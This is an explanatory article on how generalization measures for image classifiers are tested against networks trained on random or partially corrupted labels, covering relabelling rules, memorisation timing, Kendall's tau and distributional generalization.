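# Testing generalization measures with random labels and corrupted datasets

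## What is a generalization measure, and why is one wanted?

A generalization measure is a number computed from a trained neural network, or from the record of its training, to predict how well the network will perform on new data. Computing it requires no test labels, unlike measuring accuracy on held-out examples. Researchers have proposed dozens of these measures. One way to check them is to apply them to networks known in advance to generalize poorly because some or all of their training labels are wrong.

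### Training error, test error and the gap

Most of this work concerns image classification. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, contains 60,000 small photographs, each labeled with one of ten classes such as airplane, cat or truck. Researchers usually train a network on 50,000 of them, called the training set, and keep the other 10,000 as the test set. The network gives each image ten scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer.

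Training adjusts the network's weights, also called parameters, to lower a loss, which is a number that is large when the network assigns low probability to the right label and close to zero when it is confident and correct. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a small random batch of images, computes which change to the weights would lower the loss on that batch, and makes a small step in that direction. People care about the share of wrong answers, but training uses the loss instead because that share changes in jumps and has no slope for SGD to follow.

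A network's training error is the share of training images it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new image from the same source wrong. Researchers can't compute the true error because they don't have every image from the source, so they estimate it with the test error, the share of test images the network gets wrong. The generalization gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. A network that gets 2 percent of its training images and 9 percent of its test images wrong has a gap of about 7 percentage points.

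Modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples, often many more. For example, the small version of the Inception network trained on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) has 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training image. Networks of this size can interpolate, that is, reach 100 percent accuracy (or very near it) on the training set. Large networks often interpolate and still predict well, which *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls benign interpolation. In classical statistics, by contrast, such a close fit is a warning that the model has learned chance features of its sample and will predict badly.

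Suppose two networks use the same architecture, the 18-layer image classifier ResNet-18, and both classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. One scores 95 percent on the test set and the other scores 10 percent, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. They have the same training error and number of weights, but the gaps between their training and test accuracy are 5 and 90 points.

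Such pairs are easy to make. The 95 percent figure is ordinary; *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring and colleagues, 2026) reports a test error of 4.7 percent for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Training on random labels produces the other half of the pair. Zhang and colleagues trained Inception to 100 percent training accuracy on both true and random labels, and test accuracy was 85.75 percent with the true labels and 9.78 percent with the random ones. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026) reports the same pattern for a plain fully connected network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Training accuracy was above 99 percent with both real and shuffled labels, but test accuracy was 98.3 percent with real labels and 9.9 percent with shuffled ones.

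A network can generalize badly even when its training labels are correct. Göring and colleagues kept the labels correct but added a penalty that pushed the network's internal representations of same-class images apart. Training accuracy stayed near 100 percent while test accuracy fell toward chance. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues explain in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) that this can happen because an overparameterised network has many settings of its weights that minimise the training error, and plenty of them generalize badly. Which one training reaches depends on the starting weights, the update rule, the learning rate (the size of each step) and when training stops. A generalization measure is meant to distinguish a network with 95 percent test accuracy from one with 10 percent without using the test labels.

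### Proven bounds and empirical measures

Some measures come with a proof. A generalization bound is a theorem that puts a ceiling on the test error, using only quantities that a researcher can compute without test labels, and that holds with high probability over the random draw of the training set. One common form is

test error ≤ training error + √( (C + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

where m is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C is a charge for complexity. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, worked with a bound of this shape. In their case the two errors are averages over a random family of networks, and C grows with the distance between that family and another one fixed before training.

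The bound depends heavily on C. With 50,000 examples and δ at 5 percent, setting C to 2,000 gives an upper bound on error about 14 points above the training error. Setting C to 1.65 million, one for each of Inception's weights, gives a bound of about 400 percent, which is correct but useless because error cannot exceed 100 percent. A bound is vacuous when it permits an error no better than guessing, which is 50 percent with two balanced classes, 90 percent with ten, and 99 percent with a hundred. Some authors set the threshold at 100 percent instead. Classical bounds based on network size become vacuous even for small networks. According to Dziugaite and Roy, 72 units in the first layer are enough on MNIST.

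A vacuous bound cannot explain why a network generalizes, because it does not imply good performance, so researchers have tried to find tight ones. On a two-class version of MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy obtained upper bounds on the error of 16 to 22 percent, while the error on held-out data was around 3 percent. Göring and colleagues obtained a bound of 13.0 percent for their ResNet-18, which had a test error of 4.7 percent. Their method resembles ordinary testing, though, because it trains five more networks, each without a fifth of the training data, and checks predictions on the part left out. For a plain fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the same method gives a vacuous bound of 95.5 percent, while the actual test error is 44.6 percent.

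Other measures have no theorem behind them. Researchers observe, or have reason to suspect, that a quantity rises and falls with the generalization gap, and they test it. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, require only that a lower value usually go with a smaller gap and that the measure be computed without a validation set (labelled data held back for checking).

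In practice the two kinds overlap. People take a vacuous bound, drop its constants, and use what remains as an empirical measure, which is why Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, use the two terms interchangeably. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that many bounds also fail qualitatively, contrary to the usual defence that only their constants are loose. Some bounds grow as the training set grows, while the real gap shrinks. Even a proven bound therefore needs experimental testing, because a bound far above the true error need not rise and fall with it.

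### What people want from a measure

The oldest reason for wanting a generalization measure is to explain why models generalize. A test set predicts error better than any theory does, but it doesn't explain the error, because the estimate depends on every detail of one set of weights and one source of data. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues place test-set estimates at one extreme and the VC dimension at the other. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. It doesn't depend on the data, and it wrongly predicts what happens when a network gets wider or deeper. A useful theory has to fall between these extremes. Neyshabur and colleagues add two requirements: a low value of the measure must be enough to ensure generalization, and the networks people train in practice must have low values.

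Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that current proposals meet the first of these. Many accounts of benign interpolation hold that training tends to find "simple" solutions, such as those with small weights. They point out that the classical theorems link good prediction to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and they know of no theorem that links it to the simplicity of a single model. Without such a theorem, these accounts rely on the word "simple" to suggest that the solutions will predict well.

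A more practical reason to want a generalization measure is that it could help choose between models, or decide when to stop training, without holding back labelled examples for a validation set, which the network cannot learn from. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) lists this among the benefits of a good measure, along with helping automated searches over architectures and training settings. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025) presents a measure designed to replace the validation set. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, it adds about 2.5 seconds to each pass through the data, compared with 16 seconds for one check on a validation set of 1 percent. Such a substitute is less useful when labels are plentiful.

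People also want generalization measures they can use in training. If small values of a quantity go with good predictions, pushing it down during training might improve the model. Weight decay does this by penalising large weights, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does it by steering toward solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. But Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that a quantity can work as a training penalty without being a good measure. Their example is a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten leaves the network's function and test error unchanged, but the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises, can become many times larger.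 A quantity that fails as a penalty may still be a good measure, because, as Jiang and colleagues note, SGD may already favour low values of it, in which case an explicit penalty adds nothing.

### The families of measures

Parameter counts are the simplest family: the number of weights, or a VC dimension that one derives from the number of weights and layers.

Norms measure the size of the weights. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, the spectral norm is the most a layer can stretch an input, and the path norm adds up products of weights along every path from input to output. Researchers often divide a norm by the margin, which is the score of the given label minus the highest score among the other labels. The division is needed because scaling down all the weights of a ReLU network by the same factor reduces the norm without changing the network's predictions.

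Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is how fast the training loss rises when one perturbs the weights, either in the worst direction or on average over random directions. PAC-Bayes bounds use a similar idea and apply to a probability distribution over networks around the trained one. In these bounds, the term C in the formula above is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In compression bounds, C instead depends on the number of bits needed to describe the network after pruning it or rounding its weights.

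The analysis of weight spectra comes from random matrix theory. For a layer with weight matrix W, one computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW (numbers that describe how strongly the layer acts along its main directions) and compares their distribution with that of a purely random matrix. Loftus, for instance, studies the tail index, which describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rarer as their size increases.

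Measures of hidden-layer geometry use the network's internal representations of images rather than its weights. Each image becomes a point in space, and the measures assess whether images of one class lie close together. Göring and colleagues do this with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each image the majority label of the points around it.

The last family of measures is based either on the course of training or on the network's outputs alone. Examples are the speed at which the loss falls, the number of predictions that change from one pass to the next, and the entropy of the outputs, meaning how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes. The measure of Hölzl and colleagues belongs to this family. It records how well the weight change computed from each training example aligns with the current weights.

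### Kendall's tau

To grade a measure, one trains a set of networks, computes the measure and the generalization gap for each, and asks whether the two put the networks in the same order. Kendall's tau expresses the answer as one number. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Generalization gap (points) | Value of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.2 |
| B | 10 | 3.1 |
| C | 20 | 2.4 |
| D | 40 | 5.0 |

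Four models make six pairs. In five of them, the model with the larger gap also has the larger value of the measure. The exception is B and C, where C has the larger gap but the smaller value. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of all pairs, so here it is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 for perfect agreement, −1 for a complete reversal, and near 0 for a measure unrelated to the gap. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.4 means the measure ranks 70 percent of pairs correctly.

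Tau depends only on order, so a measure could be a thousand times too large and still score a perfect 1. This is why a vacuous bound can do well. The size of a mistake does not matter either. Ranking B and C in the wrong order would lower tau by the same amount even if their gaps were 10 and 10.1 points, a difference that a second training run might reverse.

The score also depends on which networks are in the set. If the set contains only the 95 percent network and the 10 percent network, tau can only be 1 or −1, and a measure that ranked them at random would score 1 half the time. A set of networks that all generalize about equally well is much harder to rank. To compare more than 40 measures, Jiang and colleagues therefore trained over 10,000 networks, varying seven hyperparameters (settings the experimenter chooses, such as width, depth and learning rate).

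## Can a network fit random labels, and how are the corrupted datasets made?

Training on random labels leaves the architecture, the number of weights and the training settings unchanged, so any change in test accuracy comes from the labels. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from the randomisation test in statistics, where one scrambles the data to see what result a method gives when there is nothing to find. In their experiments, training neither stalled nor slowed down badly, even though random labels have no connection to the images.

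### The experiments of 2016

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on six versions of the data:

- **True labels:** the original dataset.
- **Partially corrupted labels:** each image has a probability p of receiving a new label, which the experimenter draws uniformly from all the classes.
- **Random labels:** every image receives such a label.
- **Shuffled pixels:** one random rearrangement of the pixels applies to every image, in the training set and the test set alike.
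- **Random pixels:** each image has its own random rearrangement.
- **Gaussian inputs:** random values from a normal distribution, with the mean and variance of the real images, replace the pixels.

Shuffled pixels leave a network much to learn because the same rearrangement applies to every image. Random pixels preserve little more than an image's overall brightness, and Gaussian inputs remove even that. The new labels stay fixed throughout training, so an image labeled "frog" at the start keeps that label in every pass.

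The CIFAR-10 experiments used the small Inception network, a small version of AlexNet, and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. The first two are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image and apply the same weights at every position. Most runs did not use regularisation, which covers techniques such as weight decay that restrain a network from fitting its training set too closely. The learning rate and other settings were the same for true and random labels.

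| Network | Test accuracy, true labels (%) | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | The same with weight decay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.75 | 100 | 100 |
| AlexNet | 76.07 | 99.82 | did not converge |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 52.39 | 100 | 100 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 50.51 | 99.34 | 99.21 |

Like Inception, the other networks had a test accuracy of about 10 percent after training on random labels. The result nearly held on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. A larger Inception network, with its settings unchanged, fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels and got 0.11 percent of the test images right, where guessing gives 0.1 percent. The researchers thought some tuning would probably bring the fit to 100 percent. The network still fitted 87.81 percent with weight decay, and 91.18 percent with both weight decay and dropout (switching off random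 units at each training step). Randomly cropping the CIFAR-10 images, or flipping and rotating them, gave the network a slightly different picture in every pass. It still fitted the random labels, though training took longer, and reached a training accuracy of 99.93 percent with cropping and 99.28 percent with flips and rotations.

It is less surprising that a network of this size has enough weights to do this. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n different images of d pixel values each. For their CIFAR-10 images, n is 50,000 and d is 2,352, so 102,352 weights are enough, about a twelfth as many as the smallest network in the table has. The construction projects the images onto a line, where each has its own position, and puts the bend of one ReLU unit just before each position. One more unit therefore switches on at each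 successive image, and its weight can be set to bring the output to the value that image's label requires. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiments ordinary SGD also finds weights that fit.

The loss on random labels stays flat for a while at the start of training and then drops quickly. It starts to drop sooner for random pixels and Gaussian inputs than for natural images with random labels, even though noise contains less to learn. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because noise images lie farther apart than natural images of the same class, which makes it easier to give them different labels. Two photographs of dogs resemble each other, so a network that has to label one "truck" and the other "frog" must pick out small differences between them.

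With partially corrupted labels, Inception fitted the training set perfectly at every corruption level p from 0 to 1, so its generalization gap equalled its test error. The test error rose steadily with p and approached 90 percent as p approached 1. This makes the experiment useful for checking generalization measures, because it produces a series of networks whose order by generalization gap is known before anyone computes a measure. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the later version in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the work as a "framework for interrogating purported measures of generalization".

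### Four relabelling rules

The phrase "50 percent of the labels are corrupted" can mean different things, because the share of labels that end up wrong depends on how the experimenter chooses the new ones. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, set out four rules for choosing them. The percentages below assume ten classes of equal size.

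| Rule | New label of a selected image | Wrong labels if half the images are selected | Wrong labels if all are selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all classes | Any of the ten classes, including the true one | 45% | 90% |
| Uniform over wrong classes | Any of the nine other classes | 50% | 100% |
| Permutation | Selected images swap labels among themselves at random | about 45% | about 90% |
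| Pair-flip | The next class in the list (3 becomes 4, 9 becomes 0) | 50% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues drew uniformly over all classes. Suppose one selects 25,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. A draw from ten classes returns the true label one time in ten, so about 2,500 of the selected images keep their correct label and 22,500 end up wrong, which is 45 percent of the dataset. Under the wrong-class rule all 25,000 are wrong. In general, as Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, write it, relabelling with probability p over C classes gives a share of wrong labels of

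η = p(C − 1)/C.

When replacement labels are drawn uniformly from all classes, some of the images selected for corruption keep their true label. The effect is negligible with a thousand classes, but with two classes half the selected images keep their true label, so only 25 percent of the labels in a "50 percent corrupted" dataset are wrong.

Both versions are in common use. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls them symm-inc, where the draw includes the true label, and symm-exc, where it does not. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) also lists both. Results from papers that use different versions should therefore be compared only after converting the rates. With ten classes, 40 percent under the wrong-class rule matches about 44 percent under the all-class rule.

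The survey calls uniform noise unrealistic, though it is the usual baseline. Human annotators tend to confuse particular classes with each other, and rules that swap labels between similar classes imitate this better. Pair-flip is a simple rule of this kind that changes labels in one direction, for example from 3 to 4. If more than half of the 3s are labeled 4, a network that learned the pattern in the data perfectly would classify 3s as 4s, so Baygorrea and Gomes keep the pair-flip rate at 40 percent or below. Uniform noise can go much higher because it spreads the wrong labels over nine classes. The true label stays the most common one until 90 percent of the labels are wrong, when all ten labels are equally likely and carry no information about the true class.

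### Labels that are all wrong

Above 90 percent corruption, the labels again carry information about the true class. If the experimenter applies the wrong-class rule to every image, no 3 is labeled 3, and each of the other nine labels appears on about a ninth of the 3s. Every label therefore rules out one class. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, studied labels of this kind because it's easier for an annotator to name a class that an image does not belong to than to find the right one in a long list. Such labels carry less information than ordinary ones, but a network can learn from them.

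With ten equally likely classes, a correct label carries log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of information about the true class. A label known to be wrong rules out only one class, so it carries log₂(10/9), or 0.15, bits, about 4.6 percent as much. When 80 percent of a dataset's labels are wrong, its labels carry only 1.9 percent as much as correct ones. So a dataset in which every label is wrong contains more information about the true classes than one in which a fifth of the labels are right.

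Baygorrea and Gomes saw the effect on MNIST. After training on labels that were all wrong, their network classified 0.5 percent of the test images correctly. A network that had learned nothing would have scored about 10 percent, and networks trained with the all-class and permutation rules scored 10.1 percent. To score so far below chance, a network has to recognise the digit and avoid the correct label. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, accuracy was 1.6 percent. The all-wrong labels were also easier to fit. After 200 passes the network reproduced 96 percent of them, compared with 86 percent under the all-class rule and 88 percent under permutation. An experimenter who wants data with nothing to learn should therefore draw labels from all the classes, since "100 percent wrong" labels make a learnable task with a test error well above chance.

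### Shared patterns first, wrong labels later

When only some of the labels are wrong, networks usually learn the pattern in the correct ones before they fit the rest. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave early evidence of this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a network for a single epoch (one pass through the training data) from 100 different random starts, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, some examples were right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, as one would expect if the network was learning patterns that only some images share. With Gaussian noise as input, all the examples were about equally hard. They then corrupted between 20 and 80 percent of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell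 as it fitted the wrong labels.

Baygorrea and Gomes measured the timing in more detail. They trained a fully connected network with 669,706 weights on MNIST for 200 epochs and averaged the figures over ten runs. They used the wrong-class rule and Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight.

| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when half the wrong labels are fitted | Epoch when 90% are fitted | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
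|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | – | – | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, with 40 percent of the labels wrong, the network predicted the true class for 95.7 percent of the mislabelled training images. Even with 80 percent wrong labels, its best test accuracy was 86.3 percent. This makes sense because the true label is still the most common one within each class. For example, 20 percent of the 3s are still labelled 3, while each other label appears on only about 9 percent of them. By epoch 200 the network had fitted 96 to 98 percent of the wrong labels, and its test accuracy had dropped close to the share of correct labels in the training data.

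Fitting wrong labels takes much longer than fitting a clean dataset. None of the noisy runs with Adam reached 99.9 percent training accuracy in 200 epochs. With SGD and momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, all the noisy runs reached it, at a median epoch between 113 and 122, while the clean runs reached it at epoch 18.

The order isn't universal. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the reverse for networks trained on the whole training set at every step instead of on small batches. On modular arithmetic (sums in which only the remainder counts) and on MNIST, accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones. The paper's explanation is that a mislabelled example can push the weights harder than a correctly labelled one. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes another exception. It trained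 networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 clean labels and 1,400 random ones, about half of which would have been correct by luck. The larger and deeper networks reached their lowest test error after they had fitted all the random labels. Only about 10 percent of the labels were wrong, so fitting them did less harm.

Regularisation can also affect how well a network fits random labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded from runs at standard strengths that regularisers do not stop a network from fitting them. Arpit and colleagues varied the strength of each regulariser over a wide range and found that some, above all dropout, could sharply reduce the fit to random labels while accuracy on real data stayed about the same. The two findings are compatible, but they mean that a corrupted dataset alone does not determine a network's test error. Test error also depends on training time. In one run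 on MNIST with 40 percent wrong labels, test accuracy was 96.5 percent at epoch 5 and 65.9 percent at epoch 200, so a test of generalization measures has to specify when training stops.

### What a network learns when the labels are random

Random labels contain no information about the images, but a network trained on them still learns some of the images' own structure. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, studied the first layer, whose filters act directly on small patches of the image. Image patches vary much more in some directions than in others (neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, for instance), and the main directions of variation are the principal components of the data. After training on random labels, the filters varied along the same directions as the patches. Maennel and colleagues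 proved that this must happen on average for Gaussian inputs. Their proof uses symmetry. Neither the random labels nor the random starting weights favour any direction, so only the data can distinguish one direction from another.

After training on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, VGG16, a deep convolutional network, learned 25,000 different images faster than it did from a fresh start, whether the new labels were real or random. Large weights alone can speed up later training, but the advantage remained when the weights were scaled back to their original size before the second stage. In a small network, nearly all of the advantage could be reproduced without pre-training by drawing the first-layer filters at random from a distribution with the same principal components and variances as the pre-trained filters. An extension of this method to three convolutional layers used only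 the images to compute the starting weights. After 1,000 training steps on real labels, it raised training accuracy from 58 to 68 percent and test accuracy from 53 to 56 percent.

The same pre-training slowed later learning when the scale of the starting weights and the number of random classes were different. This seems to be because many ReLU units in the later layers had specialised to the first set of images and output zero for the new ones, which reduced the network's usable capacity. The slowdown was smaller in wider networks. The finding about the early layers matters more for generalization measures. The alignment appeared with real labels too, so structure in a network's first-layer weights is not evidence that its labels were right.

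### How much width and training time memorisation takes

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, asked how the cost of memorising grows with the amount of data. They trained convolutional networks of eight widths on five nested portions of CIFAR-10, from 3,125 to 50,000 images, with true labels, random labels or random pixels, and stopped each run at 100 percent training accuracy or after 100 epochs. (Networks that memorise the same random labels from different starting weights give different answers on new images, but here the question is only whether they fit.)

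The width a network needs grows roughly as a power of the number of images. With a fixed batch size, the exponent was 0.2 to 0.4 for true labels, about 0.4 for random labels and 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels. Doubling the number of randomly labelled photographs requires a network about 1.3 times as wide, and doubling the number of random-pixel images requires one 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so at an exponent of 0.5 the number of weights needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of images. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that the amount of random data small transformers (the type of network used in language models) could store also rose about linearly with their number of weights.

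For one fairly wide network, Attri and Guth also recorded the epoch at which training accuracy reached 95 percent. Since each epoch shows every image once, this is the number of times the network has to see an image. A simple formula fitted the results:

t₉₅(n) = a + b/n

Here n is the number of training images, and b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. The number of passes needed for a very large dataset, a, was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. By this formula, a network needs about 59 passes to learn 3,125 random labels but only about 36 to learn 50,000. One would expect such a drop with true labels, because each new picture of a truck helps the network learn the others, but it's much stranger with random labels, which have no pattern in common.

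Larger datasets may need fewer passes partly because each pass contains more updates. With the batch size fixed, one epoch is 29 updates for the smallest portion and 463 for the full dataset, and the full dataset takes about ten times as many updates in total. When Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset, keeping the updates per epoch constant, the number of passes still fell for random labels. For random pixels, the benefit disappeared at the larger sizes, and the network failed to memorise portions of a quarter of the dataset or more within 100 epochs. They trained only one network per setting and describe the random-pixel runs as irregular, so these details could change with repetition. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found the opposite trend on MNIST, where a fully connected network needed more epochs as the number of images grew. Their training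 images were partly Gaussian noise. The two experiments differ in architecture, dataset and accuracy threshold, and neither identifies the cause.

The results for random pixels also qualify the explanation that noise images are easy to fit because they lie far apart. With enough width, the network fit them in fewer passes than randomly labelled photographs, as in 2016, but it needed more width to fit them at all. This matters when a set of test networks varies both width and labels, because a narrow network may fit the true labels but fail to fit random ones. On random labels, it then has a high training error as well as a high test error, so its generalization gap is smaller than that of a wide network with the same test error.

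## What must a measure show under corruption, and which measures fail at once?

A network trained on uniformly random labels for ten equally common classes gets 90 percent of new images wrong. We know this without a test set because the labels have no connection to the images. To test a generalization measure, one can train a network on the true CIFAR-10 labels and an identical network on random labels until both fit their training sets, then compute the measure for each. The measure fails if it is no higher for the random-label network. For the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues, the generalization gap is 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random labels. A measure that misses a difference this large cannot explain why networks generalize.

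Only the labels change, so any explanation of the 14-point gap based only on the architecture, the number of weights, the optimizer or the images would apply equally to the network with the 90-point gap. Neyshabur and colleagues expect a suitable measure to be substantially lower for models trained on true labels than for models trained on random ones.

A bound must also be at least 90 percent on random labels, apart from the rare failures that its δ allows. A bound of 60 percent would indicate a mistake in the theorem or the calculation. Every correct bound is therefore vacuous on random labels, and it is useful only if it falls well below 90 percent on the true labels.

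### Graded corruption and noise images

With only two networks, a measure unrelated to the generalization gap has an even chance of putting them in the right order. Testing at several levels of label corruption makes a lucky ordering less likely. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) changed the labels of 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent of 5,000 training images and trained every network to 100 percent training accuracy. A measure that ranked four networks at random, one from each level, would get the order right one time in 24.

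The measure should also track the size of the change in test error. If the test error rises by about the same amount at each step of corruption, a measure that doubles when the first wrong labels appear and then stays level separates clean data from corrupted data but gives little indication of how much harm the corruption did. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) list seven requirements for a theory of generalization, the first of which is that the predicted error should scale correctly with the difficulty of the data. For a fixed network and number of training images, the prediction should be higher for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, and higher still for a dataset with corrupted labels.

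Training on randomly labelled photographs and on randomly labelled Gaussian noise leads to the same 90-point gap, so a sound measure should give the two cases similar values. If the values differ a lot, the measure is responding to something about the images that doesn't affect the gap. In the 2016 experiments, the loss began to fall sooner on noise than on randomly labelled photographs, so a measure based on early training progress would rate the noise network as better even though both networks have the same gap.

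Corruption tests are more useful for rejecting measures than for confirming them. Jiang and colleagues warn that training with different fractions of random labels changes the dataset artificially, and that a correlation found across such models may not hold in ordinary use.

### Which test labels?

When some training labels are wrong, we can reasonably measure error on test images against either their true classes or labels corrupted by the same rule as the training labels. The two choices can give very different generalization gaps.

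If a dataset has ten equally common classes and we redraw the labels of half the training images uniformly from all ten, 45 percent of the labels end up wrong, as in the previous section. An image has its true label with probability 0.55 and each of the nine other labels with probability 0.05. We consider three idealised networks in this setting.

| Network | Training error | Error on clean test labels | Error on freshly corrupted test labels | Gap, clean | Gap, corrupted |
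|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the true class | 45% | 0% | 45% | −45 | 0 |
| Fits every training label, predicts the true class on new images | 0% | 0% | 45% | 0 | 45 |
| Fits every training label, reproduces the label noise on new images | 0% | 45% | 67.5% | 45 | 67.5 |

The 67.5 percent in the last row comes from two independent draws. For a new image, the network predicts the true class with probability 0.55 and each other class with probability 0.05, and the corrupted test label follows the same distribution. They agree with probability

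0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.3025 + 0.0225 = 0.325,

so they disagree 67.5 percent of the time. In general, if the experimenter redraws a share p of the labels, the error of this third network is 0.9p on clean labels and 1.8p − 0.9p² on corrupted ones. The two are equal at p = 0 and p = 1, so the choice of test labels makes no difference for perfectly clean or fully random data. It matters at every level in between.

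Measuring the gap on corrupted rather than clean labels can even reverse a ranking. On clean labels, the third network at p = 0.5 has a gap of 45 points and the second network at p = 0.8 has a gap of 0, so the third is worse. On corrupted labels, the gaps are 67.5 and 72 points, so the second is worse. A measure that ranks this pair correctly for clean labels therefore ranks it wrongly for corrupted labels, and vice versa.

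A theorem about generalization assumes that the training examples and the new ones come from the same source, so when the training labels are corrupted, its bound applies to the error on new examples with corrupted labels. Clean test labels are the natural choice for measuring how well a network recognises frogs, and they are common in practice. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), for example, plots test accuracy on clean labels beside training accuracy on the corrupted labels. Suppose a bound gives 70 percent for the third network. That is 25 points above the error on clean labels, but only 2.5 points above the error on corrupted labels, which is the error the theorem is about.

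The corrupted standard also sets a minimum for the gap. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if the best possible classifier has an error of q on a noisy source, a network with zero training error must have a gap of at least q, however much data it has seen. Here q is 45 percent, which is the gap of the second network. They conclude that bounds on the gap become vacuous for networks that fit noisy data perfectly. That conclusion is too strong in this example, where a bound of 50 percent would still be far better than guessing, but no such bound could shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.

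Baygorrea and Gomes measured memorisation by how much a network's predictions depend on an image's assigned label once its true class is known. They computed this on the training images and on test images whose noisy labels they drew after training. The network can't have memorised labels that didn't exist yet, so the test value should be zero. In their runs it stayed near zero while the training value rose.

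### Do networks reproduce label noise?

Many networks behave much like the third row of the table. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled CIFAR-10 with two classes, animal and object, and then changed the label of 30 percent of the cats to "object", which made 3 percent of all labels wrong. They trained a wide residual network, a type of deep convolutional network, until it fitted every label. The network then classified roughly 30 percent of the cats in the test set as objects. Its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected, although no training label had distinguished cats from dogs or horses.

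They call the general pattern distributional generalization. Ordinary generalization requires only that the average error rate be similar on training and test images. Distributional generalization requires the whole pattern of outputs to be similar, including which groups of images receive which wrong labels. In a second experiment, they changed the labels of one CIFAR-10 class to those of another with probability p and raised p from 0 to 1. An ideal classifier would switch from never giving the wrong label to always giving it when p passed 50 percent. The network's rate of wrong labels on test images instead rose roughly in proportion to p. In a third experiment, images in each class kept their label half the time and otherwise received the label of one of two other classes, with probabilities of 20 and 30 percent. The test predictions showed nearly the same pattern of confusions. Decision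 trees and kernel classifiers behaved similarly.

Nakkiran and Bansal prove the result for a simpler method, the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. If the training image nearest to a cat is nearly always a cat, and 30 percent of the training cats are labelled "object", then about 30 percent of new cats get that label. The proof also requires that the nearest training images, taken over many new images, form a fair sample of the data. For neural networks the claim remains a conjecture supported by experiments, and Nakkiran and Bansal do not know exactly when it holds.

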